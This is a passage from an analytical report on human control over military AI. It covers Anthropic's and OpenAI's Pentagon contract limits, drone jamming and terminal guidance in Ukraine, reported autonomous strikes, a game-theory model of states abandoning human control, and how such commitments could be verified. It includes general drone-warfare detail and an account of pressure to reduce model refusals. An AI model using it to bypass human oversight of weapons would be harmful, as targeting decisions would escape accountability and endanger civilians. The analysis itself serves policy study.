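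The same amendment lets OpenAI place its engineers in "warfighting support settings", including the commands that run military operations. Engineers there might notice a forbidden use, which Anthropic could not do from outside. But their job is to help the military use the system, and they would have to raise any objection with the people they work beside.

Two other documents indicate that the Pentagon asked OpenAI to minimise how often its model refuses military requests. OpenAI and the Pentagon said these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract contains no such provision. The drafts would still show what the Pentagon wanted at some stage of the talks. When a model refuses a request, the company's limit takes effect without anyone there having to monitor the model's use, so a customer that wants no limits beyond the law has good reason to ask for fewer refusals.

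The records complicate both sides' accounts of the original 2025 deals. All four companies, including Anthropic, agreed to help refine their models for areas such as "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, told The Intercept that this casts doubt on the companies' supposed red lines. The doubt seems overstated in Anthropic's case, since an autonomous system need not be a weapon and Amodei had offered to help make autonomous weapons reliable. The Pentagon, meanwhile, was paying the companies to forecast their models' risks. Anthropic forecast that Claude could not safely run a lethal weapon by itself, and the Pentagon objected when the company wrote that into its terms.

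There is no evidence in the records or court files that Anthropic's limits ever changed what the Pentagon did. The limits were purely contractual, and Judge Lin notes that the company had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the department used Claude. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in March that US Central Command had used Claude in the Iran campaign for tasks including "target identification", which the limits allowed. Amodei told Bloomberg he did not know whether his company's tools had played a part in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren.

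### How much bargaining power a supplier has left

While both lawsuits were under way, Trump signed NSPM-11, the June memorandum that also ordered the update of Directive 3000.09. It includes provisions on the two most obvious threats in such a dispute, that the government will end its contract with an AI company and that the vendor will disable systems the government uses.

The termination provisions probably change the government's legal position only slightly, because federal agencies can normally end a contract for their own convenience. They may still affect negotiations, since a company that insists on a limit has to assume that officials will use this power, particularly when seven or eight competitors have already signed. Termination is nonetheless the mildest outcome for the supplier, which loses one customer and keeps the rest.

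A rule against disabling systems would not have affected Anthropic, which could not switch Claude off once the Pentagon had installed it. The rule could matter more to OpenAI, which has said it will run its models only in data centres. A company that operates the computers, or has engineers on site, might be able to suspend service to a customer that breaks the contract. If the government forbids this, the company can still complain or sue, but either would take much longer than an attack.

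Suppliers keep some power when the government wants something new. In April, about a month after the designation, Anthropic announced a more capable model, Mythos. White House officials discussed working with the company on it, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun to use it. The government was apparently willing to deal with a supplier it had labelled a security risk when that supplier had something it badly wanted. This power lasts only until a competitor catches up, and it doesn't help to hold the government to a contract it has already signed.

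The D.C. Circuit's ruling may weaken suppliers more than NSPM-11 does. The ruling could let the Pentagon use FASCSA against American companies whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. Seventeen former national security officials from administrations of both parties have asked the court to reconsider. They argue that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation", as quoted in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The risk is greatest for a company that trains its model to refuse certain tasks, because the court counted Claude's refusals and training against Anthropic.

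Anthropic could afford to refuse the clause. It told the court that the full set of measures against it could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026, but Lin's injunction blocked the broadest of them. On 19 November it raised $81.3 billion in a stock market listing, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A drone maker that sells almost everything to one defence ministry would have much more to lose by refusing the same clause.

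## Jamming and autonomous drones in the war in Ukraine

A person required by a contract or an order to approve every strike needs a way to communicate with the weapon. In Ukraine, both armies jam drones' radio links, so pilots often lose contact just before impact. The usual remedy is terminal guidance, which completes an attack on a target the pilot has already chosen. Some drones have reportedly chosen targets themselves, though the evidence is much stronger for some cases than for others.

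### How jamming breaks the link

The most common strike drone in Ukraine is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that a pilot steers by radio while watching video from its camera. Jammers broadcast noise on the frequencies that carry the commands and the video. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study based on dozens of interviews with military officials and drone makers, describes two kinds of Russian jamming. Portable jammers that protect valuable equipment have a range of 200 or 300 metres, so the pilot loses the video during the final approach. Larger jammers, powered by big generators, cover much wider areas.

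The link can also fail without enemy jamming. Ukraine's own jammers sometimes block Ukrainian drones, and hills and buildings cut the signal. Even a working link can lag by two or three seconds, a long delay when the target is a moving truck.

With terminal guidance, the pilot puts a cursor over the target before the link fails and hands control to a small computer on the drone. The computer follows the target in the camera image and steers the drone towards it. The Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics sells an add-on module that does this. According to The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025), early versions worked from 400 metres away and the summer 2025 version from 2,000 metres. NORDA had supplied more than 50,000 modules by the end of 2025.

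With the longer range, more time passes between the pilot's approval and the drone's impact. At 70 miles an hour, about the top speed of these quadcopters, a drone covers 400 metres in 13 seconds and 2,000 metres in just over a minute. If the link fails as soon as the pilot hands over control, nobody can call off the attack during that time.

Jamming doesn't make autonomy unavoidable, because a fibre-optic cable can keep a pilot in control of a drone until impact. Both armies could use these cables, and some units do, although a cable limits where the drone can fly. Some demand for autonomy would remain even if radio links couldn't be jammed, because armies have other reasons to want fewer pilots. Ukraine has far fewer soldiers than Russia, and drone pilots have become prime targets.

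### Hit rates with and without terminal guidance

The best available figures are estimates from people who use or sell the equipment.

| Drone and pilot | Reported success rate | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Most small, cheap FPV drones | 10–15% | Frontline operators interviewed by CSIS |
| FPV drones with highly skilled pilots | 30–50% | The same operators |
| Drones without autonomous navigation | 10–20% | Several military and company interviewees, also in CSIS |
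| Drones with it, including terminal guidance | 70–80% | The same interviewees |
| Bumblebee, with terminal guidance | Over 70% direct hits | The maker's sales pamphlet |

CSIS does not say how many flights these rates are based on, and nobody seems to have published a trial that sent both kinds of drone against the same targets under the same jamming. The definition of success is also loose. Ukrainian forces expect the drone to land within a "reasonable radius", so it will probably hit the tank but may miss the spot where a hit would destroy it. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* (2025) notes that Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the study, once advised the Ukrainian government. That gave her good access, but it may also have made her readier to accept what she heard.

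According to the study, autonomous navigation makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed. That is right for a unit that starts with a 20% success rate, but a unit that starts at 10% would become seven or eight times more likely to succeed. The study also includes an estimate that crews can often use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. This may be the same estimate in another form rather than separate evidence, because a crew that succeeds 12% of the time needs about eight attempts on average, and one that succeeds 75% of the time needs one or two.

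Terminal guidance helps a skilled pilot less, and may not help at all when the link is clear. Ukrainian technicians told The New York Times that AI-enhanced weapons tended to be less accurate than those under skilled human control. These accounts are compatible if the software performs worse than a good pilot with a working link but better than any pilot without one. The advantage of terminal guidance would then depend on how much jamming there is.

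None of these rates measures whether the target was correct. If a pilot mistakes a bus for a troop carrier and the drone hits the bus, the attack counts as a success.

### How the human decision moves earlier

Terminal guidance works against a portable jammer because the pilot can see the target from outside the jammed area. It helps much less if the jamming starts many kilometres before the target, because the pilot then never sees the target. Either someone has to give the drone a fixed location in advance, or the drone has to find the target itself.

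Suppose a crew sends a drone with only terminal guidance after the radar truck from the earlier example. The crew has looked at that truck and chosen it. If the truck drives behind trees, the drone loses it and the attack fails.

An engineer could fix this by letting the software search nearby and resume the attack when it finds the truck again. But if two similar trucks come out of the trees, the software might follow the wrong one. With this change, the crew would be approving an attack on whichever vehicle the software identifies as their truck.

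The next improvement would let the crew approve a convoy as the target and leave the drone to choose a vehicle. If the first truck were already burning, the drone could move on to the second. The crew would see the convoy before approving the attack but wouldn't know which driver it would kill.

Finally, the crew could send the drone to search a square on the map and attack any military truck there. They may never have seen the truck it hits. They make their last decision at launch, often more than 20 minutes before the strike at common distances, and they choose only a type of target and a place.

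Each change fixes a failure in the previous version, so a company can end up with a drone that needs no pilot without having set out to build one. Some companies do intend to remove the pilot. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian firm whose terminal guidance module costs about $50 to $100, told CSIS that the module was the first of five stages. It was already testing automatic bomb release and automatic targeting. Once it combines them, it hopes a pilot will only have to launch the drone and mark a point on a map, and the drone will fly there, bomb a target and return in radio silence. CSIS regards this plan as typical of Ukrainian companies.

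*Drone Swarms Go to War*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes small groups of Ukrainian drones whose software determines which of them attacks first and when. This doesn't necessarily reduce human control over targets, since a person could have approved each target beforehand.

### The Bumblebee and Operation Spiderweb

The best-documented case of a drone finishing an attack alone involves the Bumblebee, a quadcopter supplied by a venture of Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. In 2025 a Ukrainian crew used one against a warehouse near the village of Borysivka, where they suspected a Russian drone team was hiding. Jammers had already stopped two ordinary drones. The pilot and his navigator chose a building, checked it against a map and switched the Bumblebee to automatic. Video from another drone showed that it hit the building's wall even though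 it had lost its link on the way down. Nobody could tell whether the strike had hurt anyone.

The account in The New York Times comes from a reporter who visited units and manufacturers over 18 months. Russian specialists who took apart a captured Bumblebee also concluded that it could operate in "total radio silence", and they had little reason to exaggerate a Ukrainian weapon's abilities. There is therefore good evidence that the Bumblebee can complete an attack without a radio link. Its hit rate is much less certain because the figure comes from a sales pamphlet (DroneXL, 2026).

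People chose the target at Borysivka, so the strike doesn't show that the Bumblebee selects its own targets. But its software marks possible targets, including soldiers on foot, with green squares, often before the pilot has noticed them. A pilot who attacks only marked targets has left much of the search to the software.

*Autonomous Systems Wage War*, also from DeepLearning.AI, reports that in Operation Spiderweb, on 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked dozens of Russian bombers with 117 drones it had smuggled into Russia. The number of drones doesn't show whether people or software selected each aircraft, and people can choose targets days in advance when bombers are parked at a known airfield. Even if software flew the last part of some attacks, that would be terminal guidance unless the software also selected the bombers.

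### Russia's V2U

Ukraine's military intelligence service said in June 2025 that the V2U, a new Russian strike drone, could "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence". Hubina (2025) reported the claim in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) said the drone would be a significant advance if the reports were true.

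CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* later went further and concluded that Russia had "likely" used a fully autonomous drone in combat. It relied on Ukrainian analysis of captured V2U drones, which found a computer powerful enough to run AI but no components that would let an operator control them. It also cited the drones' behavior, including choosing targets independently and coordinating in groups using painted or other visual markings.

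But UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, says operators can fly the V2U by hand over a mobile phone network, using a Ukrainian SIM card. A drone flown this way does have a link to an operator. The two descriptions may concern different versions. If so, a pilot could have chosen the target for some V2Us, and a particular V2U strike was not necessarily autonomous.

There is fairly good evidence that Russia has built a drone that can choose targets, but weaker evidence about what happened in any particular attack. Nearly all the evidence comes from Ukraine, which has the wreckage but also an interest in making Russian weapons look alarming.

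### The "Terminator" drones

New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) reports a claim for which there is little evidence. In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, described a test from about two years earlier in which fully autonomous drones set out to destroy anything in a given area. By his account, ten quadcopters flew to the front in eastern Ukraine and switched to "Terminator mode". Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead."

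Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) says that two Russian soldiers died and that a manufacturer has "confirmed" it, but the confirmation comes from Kokhanovskyy, who made the original claim, so it isn't independent evidence. There was apparently no video of the attack. People inferred the deaths from bodies that piloted drones found afterwards, but soldiers near that part of the front were dying from many causes. Two months later, the journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) was more careful and treated the test as unconfirmed.

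Kokhanovskyy sells drones and was speaking at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy in London, so he had reasons to impress his audience. But he was admitting to something that Ukraine's rules reportedly prohibit, so he is a little less likely to have invented it entirely. If the test happened as he described, humans were out of the loop and had given the drones an area but no description of a target.

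### The deaths in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Ukrainian officials and drone experts say that people had programmed the drone to reach that station, and that its software then picked the exact target, most likely the propane tanks (Kramer, 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, *New York Times*).

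The investigators found no antenna on the drones, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) adds that none of the six or so drones in the group was transmitting radio signals. This is good evidence that no pilot was steering them. As with the Kargu-2 in Libya, it doesn't show that the drones chose their targets, since a drone flying to programmed coordinates needs no antenna.

They also found a camera and an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars. Nvidia confirmed the model from photographs. Bondar told Kramer that the computer was "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. However, she wrote in her own study for CSIS that Quantum Systems puts Jetson Orin computers in its Vector reconnaissance drones, which human operators control. The computer in Zaporizhzhia held pictures of the terrain for navigation and could have been installed only for that purpose.

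The code is the most important evidence. Ukrainian officials said it was unencrypted and showed which objects the developers had trained the drone to recognise and attack, such as propane tanks. If they are right, the software did more than navigate. But Kramer doesn't mention anyone outside Ukraine examining the code. The two wrecks that officials showed reporters were from other drones, and Meduza notes that the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians doesn't appear in the article.

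It is therefore very likely that nobody was flying the drone. Its software probably chose what to hit, though this is less certain. Even if it did, "fully autonomous" may be too strong, because a person chose the petrol station. If the station was the target, the software only picked a point to aim at, much as a homing missile might pick one side of a building, but if the target was a propane tank, the software selected it.

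More human control might not have saved the three people. The drone crashed before reaching the station, so their deaths don't show that the software mistook them for something else. Local air defence officials say Russia has been aiming these drones at fuel pumps and propane tanks. A pilot with the same orders would also have tried to blow up the petrol station.

Ukrainian companies have worked on a similar function. The founder of one, X-Drone, told The New York Times in 2025 that the company had trained software to search for a stationary target such as an oil-storage tank, identify it and hit it without a pilot.

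### What people still control

Human pilots still control the drones in most drone attacks in Ukraine. In 2025, drones under full human control were far more common than semi-autonomous ones and caused most battlefield wounds. In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, equal to about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. Meduza reported in August 2026 that the Russian and Ukrainian armies had used machine vision on a large scale only to follow targets that an operator had already chosen.

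People also do much of the work in long-range strikes. An operator of the Lyutyi, a Ukrainian drone that attacks Russian oil refineries, told CSIS that he usually receives a 15- to 20-page file on the target before a mission. The drone flies part of the route by itself, but the final approach is mainly manual.

Automation has gone further in air defence. In June 2026 Ukraine announced that an interceptor had shot down a Russian Shahed attack drone with 95% of the process automated, from launch to destruction. Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026) reports that the operator only had to click once. A Shahed has nobody on board, so a mistaken interception is less likely to kill anyone than a mistaken attack on a truck, although falling debris can still kill people.

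Ukrainian officials told CSIS that people would continue to make decisions to attack. The study calls this a human-in-the-loop approach but describes it as letting operators override the drone's autonomous functions. An override alone would put a human on the loop rather than in it, and it wouldn't work if jamming cut the operator's link to the drone. The study adds that people may later move to "higher-level supervision".

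Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage, according to Small Wars Journal. But CSIS found in 2025 that no Ukrainian law or policy defined an autonomous weapon, so it is unclear what the prohibition covers. In July 2026, Mykhailo Fedorov, who had just lost his job as defence minister, said that a drone that chooses its own targets, with no radio link to a pilot, had carried out test strikes in Russian-occupied Crimea. He told Kramer that it was not in mass production (*Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*, 2026).

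Fedorov's statement is better evidence than Kokhanovskyy's, because Fedorov had recently run the ministry responsible. However, he gave no details of the targets, and he named this weapon among the technologies he might work on in the private sector. While still minister, he had said "only autonomous weapons" could give the world security. *Enter the killer robots* (Kramer, 2026) reports his aides' reassurance that the AI mostly identified equipment and not soldiers. That may be true of most systems in use, but the Bumblebee marks soldiers on foot, and a targeting kit from the Ukrainian company ZIR System can recognise infantry and civilian cars.

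Drone makers disagree on how much autonomy to allow. Quantum Systems repeated its case for human control to CSIS, and Schmidt has stressed the need for human oversight. ZIR System wants a drone that can fly, find targets and attack them on its own. Under The Fourth Law's plan, a person would still decide when to launch and where to send the drone, but would not have to see what it bombed.

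## Why commitments may weaken under competition

Drone makers in Ukraine have handed more work to software because earlier drones failed without it. Rivalry could push armies in the same direction even where the radio works, and even if nobody involved wants humans out of the loop. The argument has four premises:

1. An armed force gains a military advantage if it stops requiring human control over its weapons' choice of targets.
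2. Its rivals are likely to take that advantage.
3. Nobody can see who is holding back, so a state that keeps human control can't be sure that others do.
4. A government that wants less human control can replace a supplier that refuses to provide it.

If this argument is right, governments have a reason to drop their requirements for human control, and companies to drop their promises, even if they would all prefer that everyone kept them. Papperger, Rheinmetall's chief executive, accepts part of the argument. According to the Bulgarian newspaper Standart (2026), he warned that if an enemy let AI make final decisions, other states could come under enormous pressure to do the same.

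### How well the premises hold up

Removing the human helps most when people are too slow. David Omand, the former GCHQ head, argues in Engelsberg Ideas that speed is forcing people out of battlefield decisions without anyone choosing this. His examples are missiles that arrive seconds after the radar warning, jammed communications, and swarms that attack faster than anyone can think. But fast missiles and swarms are mainly a problem for defenders, who already let machines such as a ship's close-in gun fire at incoming weapons. Terminal guidance overcomes much of the jamming while a pilot still chooses the target. Omand is also not quite right that nobody chooses, because someone has to buy a weapon with an automatic mode and someone has to switch it on.

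When software speeds up an attack on a truck, most of the time saved is in finding and identifying the target. Suppose this takes a staff two hours, software cuts it to three minutes, and an operator then spends two minutes checking the result. The software has saved 117 minutes, and removing the operator would save only two more. But her check now takes up 40% of the total time, up from less than 2%, so she looks like the cause of the delay. As the software improves, her share of the time will grow and she will seem even slower.

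*The Defence Investment Plan* (2026), from Britain's Ministry of Defence, calls spending on AI a necessity "to outpace adversaries". It commits £1.8 billion to a network that links "sensors, deciders, and effectors", which seems to leave room for a person to decide.

British governments have also said for years that their rivals will be less careful. The government told a House of Lords committee in its reply that potential adversaries "are unlikely to be as responsible", according to Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting ‘responsibly’ on military AI*. The 2025 strategic defence review said that competitors were "unlikely to adhere to common ethical standards", according to a passage from the Commons record reproduced by Westminster Brief.

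These are predictions, and the evidence about what Russia has done is mixed. It has probably built a drone, the V2U, that can choose its own targets. It may also use its Lancet drones this way, but how much humans are involved is unclear, according to the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*. A Russian official could make the same case for autonomous weapons by pointing to Ukraine's Saker Scout drone, which the newspaper reports can find and strike infantry and 47 preset categories of military equipment.

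Outsiders mostly cannot tell who is keeping weapons under human control. Investigators can sometimes show that a drone flew without a pilot, as they did in Zaporizhzhia, but showing that a person studied a target before approving it is much harder. A state that keeps human control therefore gets little credit for it from its rivals. Intelligence services may know more than the public, but they also tend to plan for the worst.

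Governments can often replace a supplier. The Pentagon moved most of its classified AI work away from Anthropic within months, and there are more drone makers than makers of leading AI models. But replacing a supplier weakens human control only if the buyer wants less of it.

### A game between two states

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps separate the effects of advantage, reliability and trust. Suppose two rival states must each choose whether to keep or remove human control. The table shows one state's results, where higher numbers are better. The game is the same for its rival.

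| | Rival keeps human control | Rival removes it |
|---|---|---|
| State keeps human control | 3 | 0 |
| State removes it | 4 − c | 2 − c |

Here c is the harm to a state when its own autonomous weapons fail, for example by hitting its own troops or an ally. If the rival keeps human control, the state gains by removing its own when 4 − c is more than 3, so when c is below 1. If the rival removes human control, the state gains by doing the same when 2 − c is more than 0, so when c is below 2.

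When c is below 1, each state therefore does better by removing human control, whatever its rival does. Both states remove it and get 2 − c each, although they would have got 3 each if both had kept it. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When c is above 2, the weapons fail so badly that a state always does better by keeping human control.

When c is between 1 and 2, each state does best by copying its rival, so its choice depends on how much it trusts the rival to keep human control. Let p be the probability the state assigns to that. Keeping control has an expected value of 3p, and removing it has an expected value of p(4 − c) + (1 − p)(2 − c), which simplifies to 2 − c + 2p. Keeping control is therefore at least as good as removing it when p is at least 2 − c.

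| Cost of failures (c) | Result for each state if both remove human control | When keeping it pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | Never |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | If the rival is at least 80% likely to keep it |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | If the rival is at least 50% likely to keep it |
| 1.8 | 0.2 | If the rival is at least 20% likely to keep it |
| 2.5 | −0.5 | Always |

Making autonomous weapons more reliable can leave both states worse off, which is a problem for anyone whose only objection to these weapons is that they are unreliable. Suppose that c is 1.5 and each state thinks its rival is 70% likely to keep human control. Both keep it and get 3. Engineers then make the weapons more reliable, and c falls to 1.2. A 70% likelihood is now too low for either state to keep human control, so both remove it and get 0.8. Anthropic's offer to help the Pentagon make autonomous weapons more reliable could have this effect,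 although more reliable weapons might also kill fewer civilians in each attack.

Verification can have the opposite effect by raising p. If inspections convinced each state that its rival was 90% likely to keep human control, both would keep it even at c = 1.2. When c is below 1, even complete trust is not enough. At c = 0.5, a state certain of its rival's restraint would still get 3.5 by removing human control and 3 by keeping it.

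Verification could help even then if the two states face each other repeatedly. At c = 0.5, a state that removed human control would gain 0.5 in the first round. If its rival noticed and did the same, each would get 1.5 instead of 3 in every later round. That should deter a patient state, unless its rival can't see what it has done or the state expects the first round to decide the war.

### What the game leaves out

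The numbers are invented. A state that is alone in keeping human control gets 0, which implies that this outcome is close to a disaster for it. If it got 1.5 instead, keeping human control would be the better choice at any c above 1, and trust would no longer matter. The case for a race therefore depends heavily on how large an advantage a state gains by removing human control, and nobody has published good evidence on what that adds once software has done everything else.

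The game also treats c as a known number, but governments have to estimate it before a war, from tests that may not resemble the war. An official who wants the weapon can easily estimate it too low, particularly if failures so far have been rare or secret.

c includes only the losses that failures cause the state that owns the weapon. On 7 May 2026, two Ukrainian drones hit an oil facility in Latvia by accident. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference. Western officials told the Financial Times that the Latvian military had discussed another theory, in which the drones were heading for a Russian oil facility and locked on to the Latvian one by themselves. If that theory is right, Ukraine's use of autonomous weapons harmed a country that supports it. Civilians near the front suffer such losses too, and a state that ignores them will remove human control too soon.

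Failures may also do more harm when both sides have removed human control, because their machines could react to each other and escalate a fight before anyone understood it. If this raised c above 2 when both states removed human control, a state whose rival had already removed it would do better to keep its own. Each state might then hurry to remove human control first.

Real armed forces can make different choices for different weapons. They might remove human control over interceptors that shoot down drones but keep it for attacks on people, because c differs between the two. This makes a general collapse of human control less likely than in the game, but control could still collapse gradually as c falls for one kind of target after another.

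### Rivalry between suppliers

Companies also compete, but they have a customer who can set the same rule for all of them. If the Pentagon refused to buy any targeting software that didn't show the operator the original video, no bidder would lose a sale by including it. No government can impose such a rule on the United States, Russia and China. A company may well be right that its competitors would take a contract it refused, but the government awarding the contract could change that. A company that wants to keep its promise therefore has a commercial reason to ask for rules that bind its competitors, as Papperger has done.

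Competition between suppliers can weaken human control even when states are not competing. A company that develops weapons before anyone has ordered them, as Anduril does, may add an autonomous mode to make its product stand out, and officers may start to want that mode once they have seen it. When a government does feel threatened, it can easily get what it asks for because suppliers are competing for its orders.

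The Pentagon's plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command will affect how American suppliers compete. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the command on 30 September 2026, and a team called Project Agincourt has a year to set it up. According to MeriTalk, its leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, described their buying model in a letter on 19 October: "Competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale, and which are cut."

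Buying what works is sensible and should expose some inflated sales claims, but its effect on human control depends on what the Pentagon counts as performance. Suppose that in an exercise with heavy jamming, a drone that waits for human approval hits 60 correct targets and 1 wrong one, while a drone that chooses its own targets hits 75 correct targets and 6 wrong ones. If the judges count only correct hits, the second drone wins by 75 to 60. If they deduct five points for each wrong hit, the first wins by 55 to 45. Combat results would be an even less reliable measure, because an army may never learn which of its hits were wrong.

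The command's mission gives some idea of what it will measure. According to Vincent, a memo of 30 November describes the mission as building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying targets that cost the enemy more than the attack costs the United States. Operators are part of the cost of an attack, so a drone that needs one person's full attention will look expensive beside a swarm whose drones share an operator. Directive 3000.09 applies to the new command whether or not its mission statement repeats it, so the statement's omission of human judgment is only weak evidence that the command will neglect it.

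The model could also protect human control in one respect. West and Strasiser want the commanders of each region to choose their own mix of systems, and they wrote that nobody would declare a system "ready on paper". A commander whose troops would be near the drones has good reason to reject a drone that can't tell those troops from the enemy. But another commander might accept the same drone, so the level of human control could differ between Europe and the Pacific.

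Congress may have few chances to attach conditions. Vincent reports that a new command requires a statute, but National Law Review says the president can create one under existing law if he notifies Congress. They may be describing different things, since National Law Review adds that the special buying powers Hegseth wants may need legislation and that the Senate would have to confirm the commander. The November memo says the defense secretary can delegate the powers he already has if Congress doesn't act.

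A Senate committee has proposed a similar command with its own budget and the authority to run operational tests. The organisation responsible for spreading autonomous systems would then help judge whether they were safe to use. Army guidance issued on 1 October already calls for faster fielding of several autonomous systems by the 2028 fiscal year, including "autonomous fires", which covers weapons such as artillery and rockets. The term leaves open whether a person will approve their targets.

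### Open withdrawal and gradual redefinition

A government or company can drop a commitment openly, as Google did when it deleted its list of forbidden applications. Employees and journalists could see what had changed and when. It can also keep the wording but accept less and less human control as enough to meet the commitment. This is harder to notice, and it is the more likely outcome in Britain.

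On 23 April 2026 Luke Pollard, a British defence minister, told Parliament that his department "explicitly rules out" autonomous capabilities without context-appropriate human involvement, according to Parallel Parliament's *Armed Forces* (2026). Such involvement has been the British standard since 2022. About five weeks after Pollard's statement, the Financial Times reported that defence ministers were re-examining whether humans must always choose the targets of lethal weapons, and that some officials wanted human involvement to be optional.

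Al Carns, the armed forces minister at the time, told the newspaper that there must be a human in the loop, but that Britain also had to be able to remove the human because its adversaries wouldn't care about having one. He said this was consistent with current policy, and that some British missiles could already fly forward, identify targets and strike them.

Carns was probably right about the policy. Jessica Dorsey, a specialist in international law at Utrecht University, told the Financial Times that no specific British commitment explicitly bans removing humans from targeting decisions. The government made an almost circular statement to the UN in 2024. It said that Britain has no "fully autonomous weapon systems" and defined these as weapons that operate without context-appropriate human involvement, or outside human responsibility and accountability. Since Britain can count limits set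 in advance as human involvement, a drone that hunted for trucks while nobody could communicate with it might not be fully autonomous by this definition.

Britain appears to have kept its formula. UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document* reports a later parliamentary answer in which Pollard used the same phrase and said that human responsibility must remain. The article is undated, but it describes the mandate the UN conference adopted in November, so the answer probably came after that. Any change would most likely appear in the new policy framework on the responsible use of AI that the investment plan promises.

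In February the Ministry of Defence's *Review of MOD legislation governing autonomous systems* (2026) asked for evidence on how to make the ministry's regulations "as permissive and simple as possible", which it presents as part of a drive to cut the administrative costs of regulation by 25%. This is weaker evidence of a change in human oversight than it may seem, because the review's summary doesn't mention who chooses targets, and the rules that slow down drone companies may well be about other things, such as where they can test.

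Britain's diplomacy has been cautious too. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* reports that Britain did not join a group of 42 states that were ready to negotiate on draft rules requiring "appropriate human judgement and control". Britain did join the consensus in November, but this committed it to little. The mandate is to "develop" an instrument, a word used because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

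Redefinition can be reasonable. A rule written for missiles may not suit an interceptor that hits only unmanned drones, and a government that could never reinterpret its policy would probably avoid adopting one. But when officials change what counts as appropriate without announcing it, neither Parliament nor a rival state can tell that the standard has changed.

### Evidence of restraint

Some of the people who would use autonomous weapons are wary of them. In 2026 Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, told a conference that troops had to be "very careful" about using AI in lethal operations, the Associated Press reported. Commanders like him deal with friendly fire and failed missions, so they may estimate c more realistically than officials in a capital. But Bradley also said he could imagine AI choosing targets if people were confident it would "deliver violence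 only where we intend it to be delivered". His caution is about reliability, so it would weaken as the weapons improved.

Rival states have agreed on human control in one case. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This sets a precedent between the two strongest competitors in AI, but the agreement was easy to reach because a mistaken nuclear launch could destroy the country that made it. In this case c is far above 2, so neither side needs to trust the other. The statement included no means of verification and did not cover conventional weapons, for which the cost of a mistake is much lower.

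The ban on blinding lasers is a closer comparison, because it came from the same UN convention under which states now discuss autonomous weapons. In 1995 states agreed to prohibit lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. A Chinese company was already marketing one, and the Pentagon had been developing laser devices that could blind. States acted before such weapons were in wide use, and the ban has largely held.

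But armies gave up little by accepting the ban on blinding lasers. They could still kill the same soldiers with other weapons, and they kept lasers for measuring distance and guiding bombs. A breach would also leave evidence, since doctors can recognise laser injuries to the eye. The damage from an attack, by contrast, may not show whether a person approved it.

States have abandoned restraint when it put them at a greater military disadvantage. A protocol signed in London in 1936 required submarines to bring a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking it, unless the ship resisted or refused to stop. Obeying the rule was slow, and it was dangerous because submarines are vulnerable on the surface. Germany had accepted the protocol but abandoned it early in the Second World War. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.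 The protocol required attackers to accept delay and risk to protect people on the other side, as does a rule that someone must approve each target.

The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines is a mixed case. Most countries joined and gave up a useful weapon even though Russia, China and the United States did not, which suggests that states do not always copy their rivals. In 2025, however, Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice that they were leaving, citing the threat from Russia. They had to do so openly, because the treaty requires a member to give six months' notice and explain its reasons. A member that is at war when the six months end stays bound until the war is over. By contrast, a British minister could decide that the context no longer required a human to choose the target without having to notify anyone.

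## How a commitment to human control could be verified

If a government can loosen its standard without telling anyone, outsiders need some way to check what its weapons do. The evidence they need depends on which of three claims they are checking:

- The weapon can't attack unless a person approves the target.
- Nobody has used the weapon to attack without approval.
- Each approval was a real decision, made by someone with the time, information and authority to refuse.

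Any of these can be true while the others are false. The drone crew hunting the radar truck might have an automatic mode that they never switch on. Another drone might be unable to fire without its operator's approval, but if she approves every dot on her screen within twenty seconds, her approval is nominal.

A company knows the most about what its weapon can do, so it can best support a claim about the design. Only the armed force has good evidence about how people used the weapon. A company that says a human always decides is usually making all three claims but has evidence only for the one about design.

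### Why looking at the weapon isn't enough

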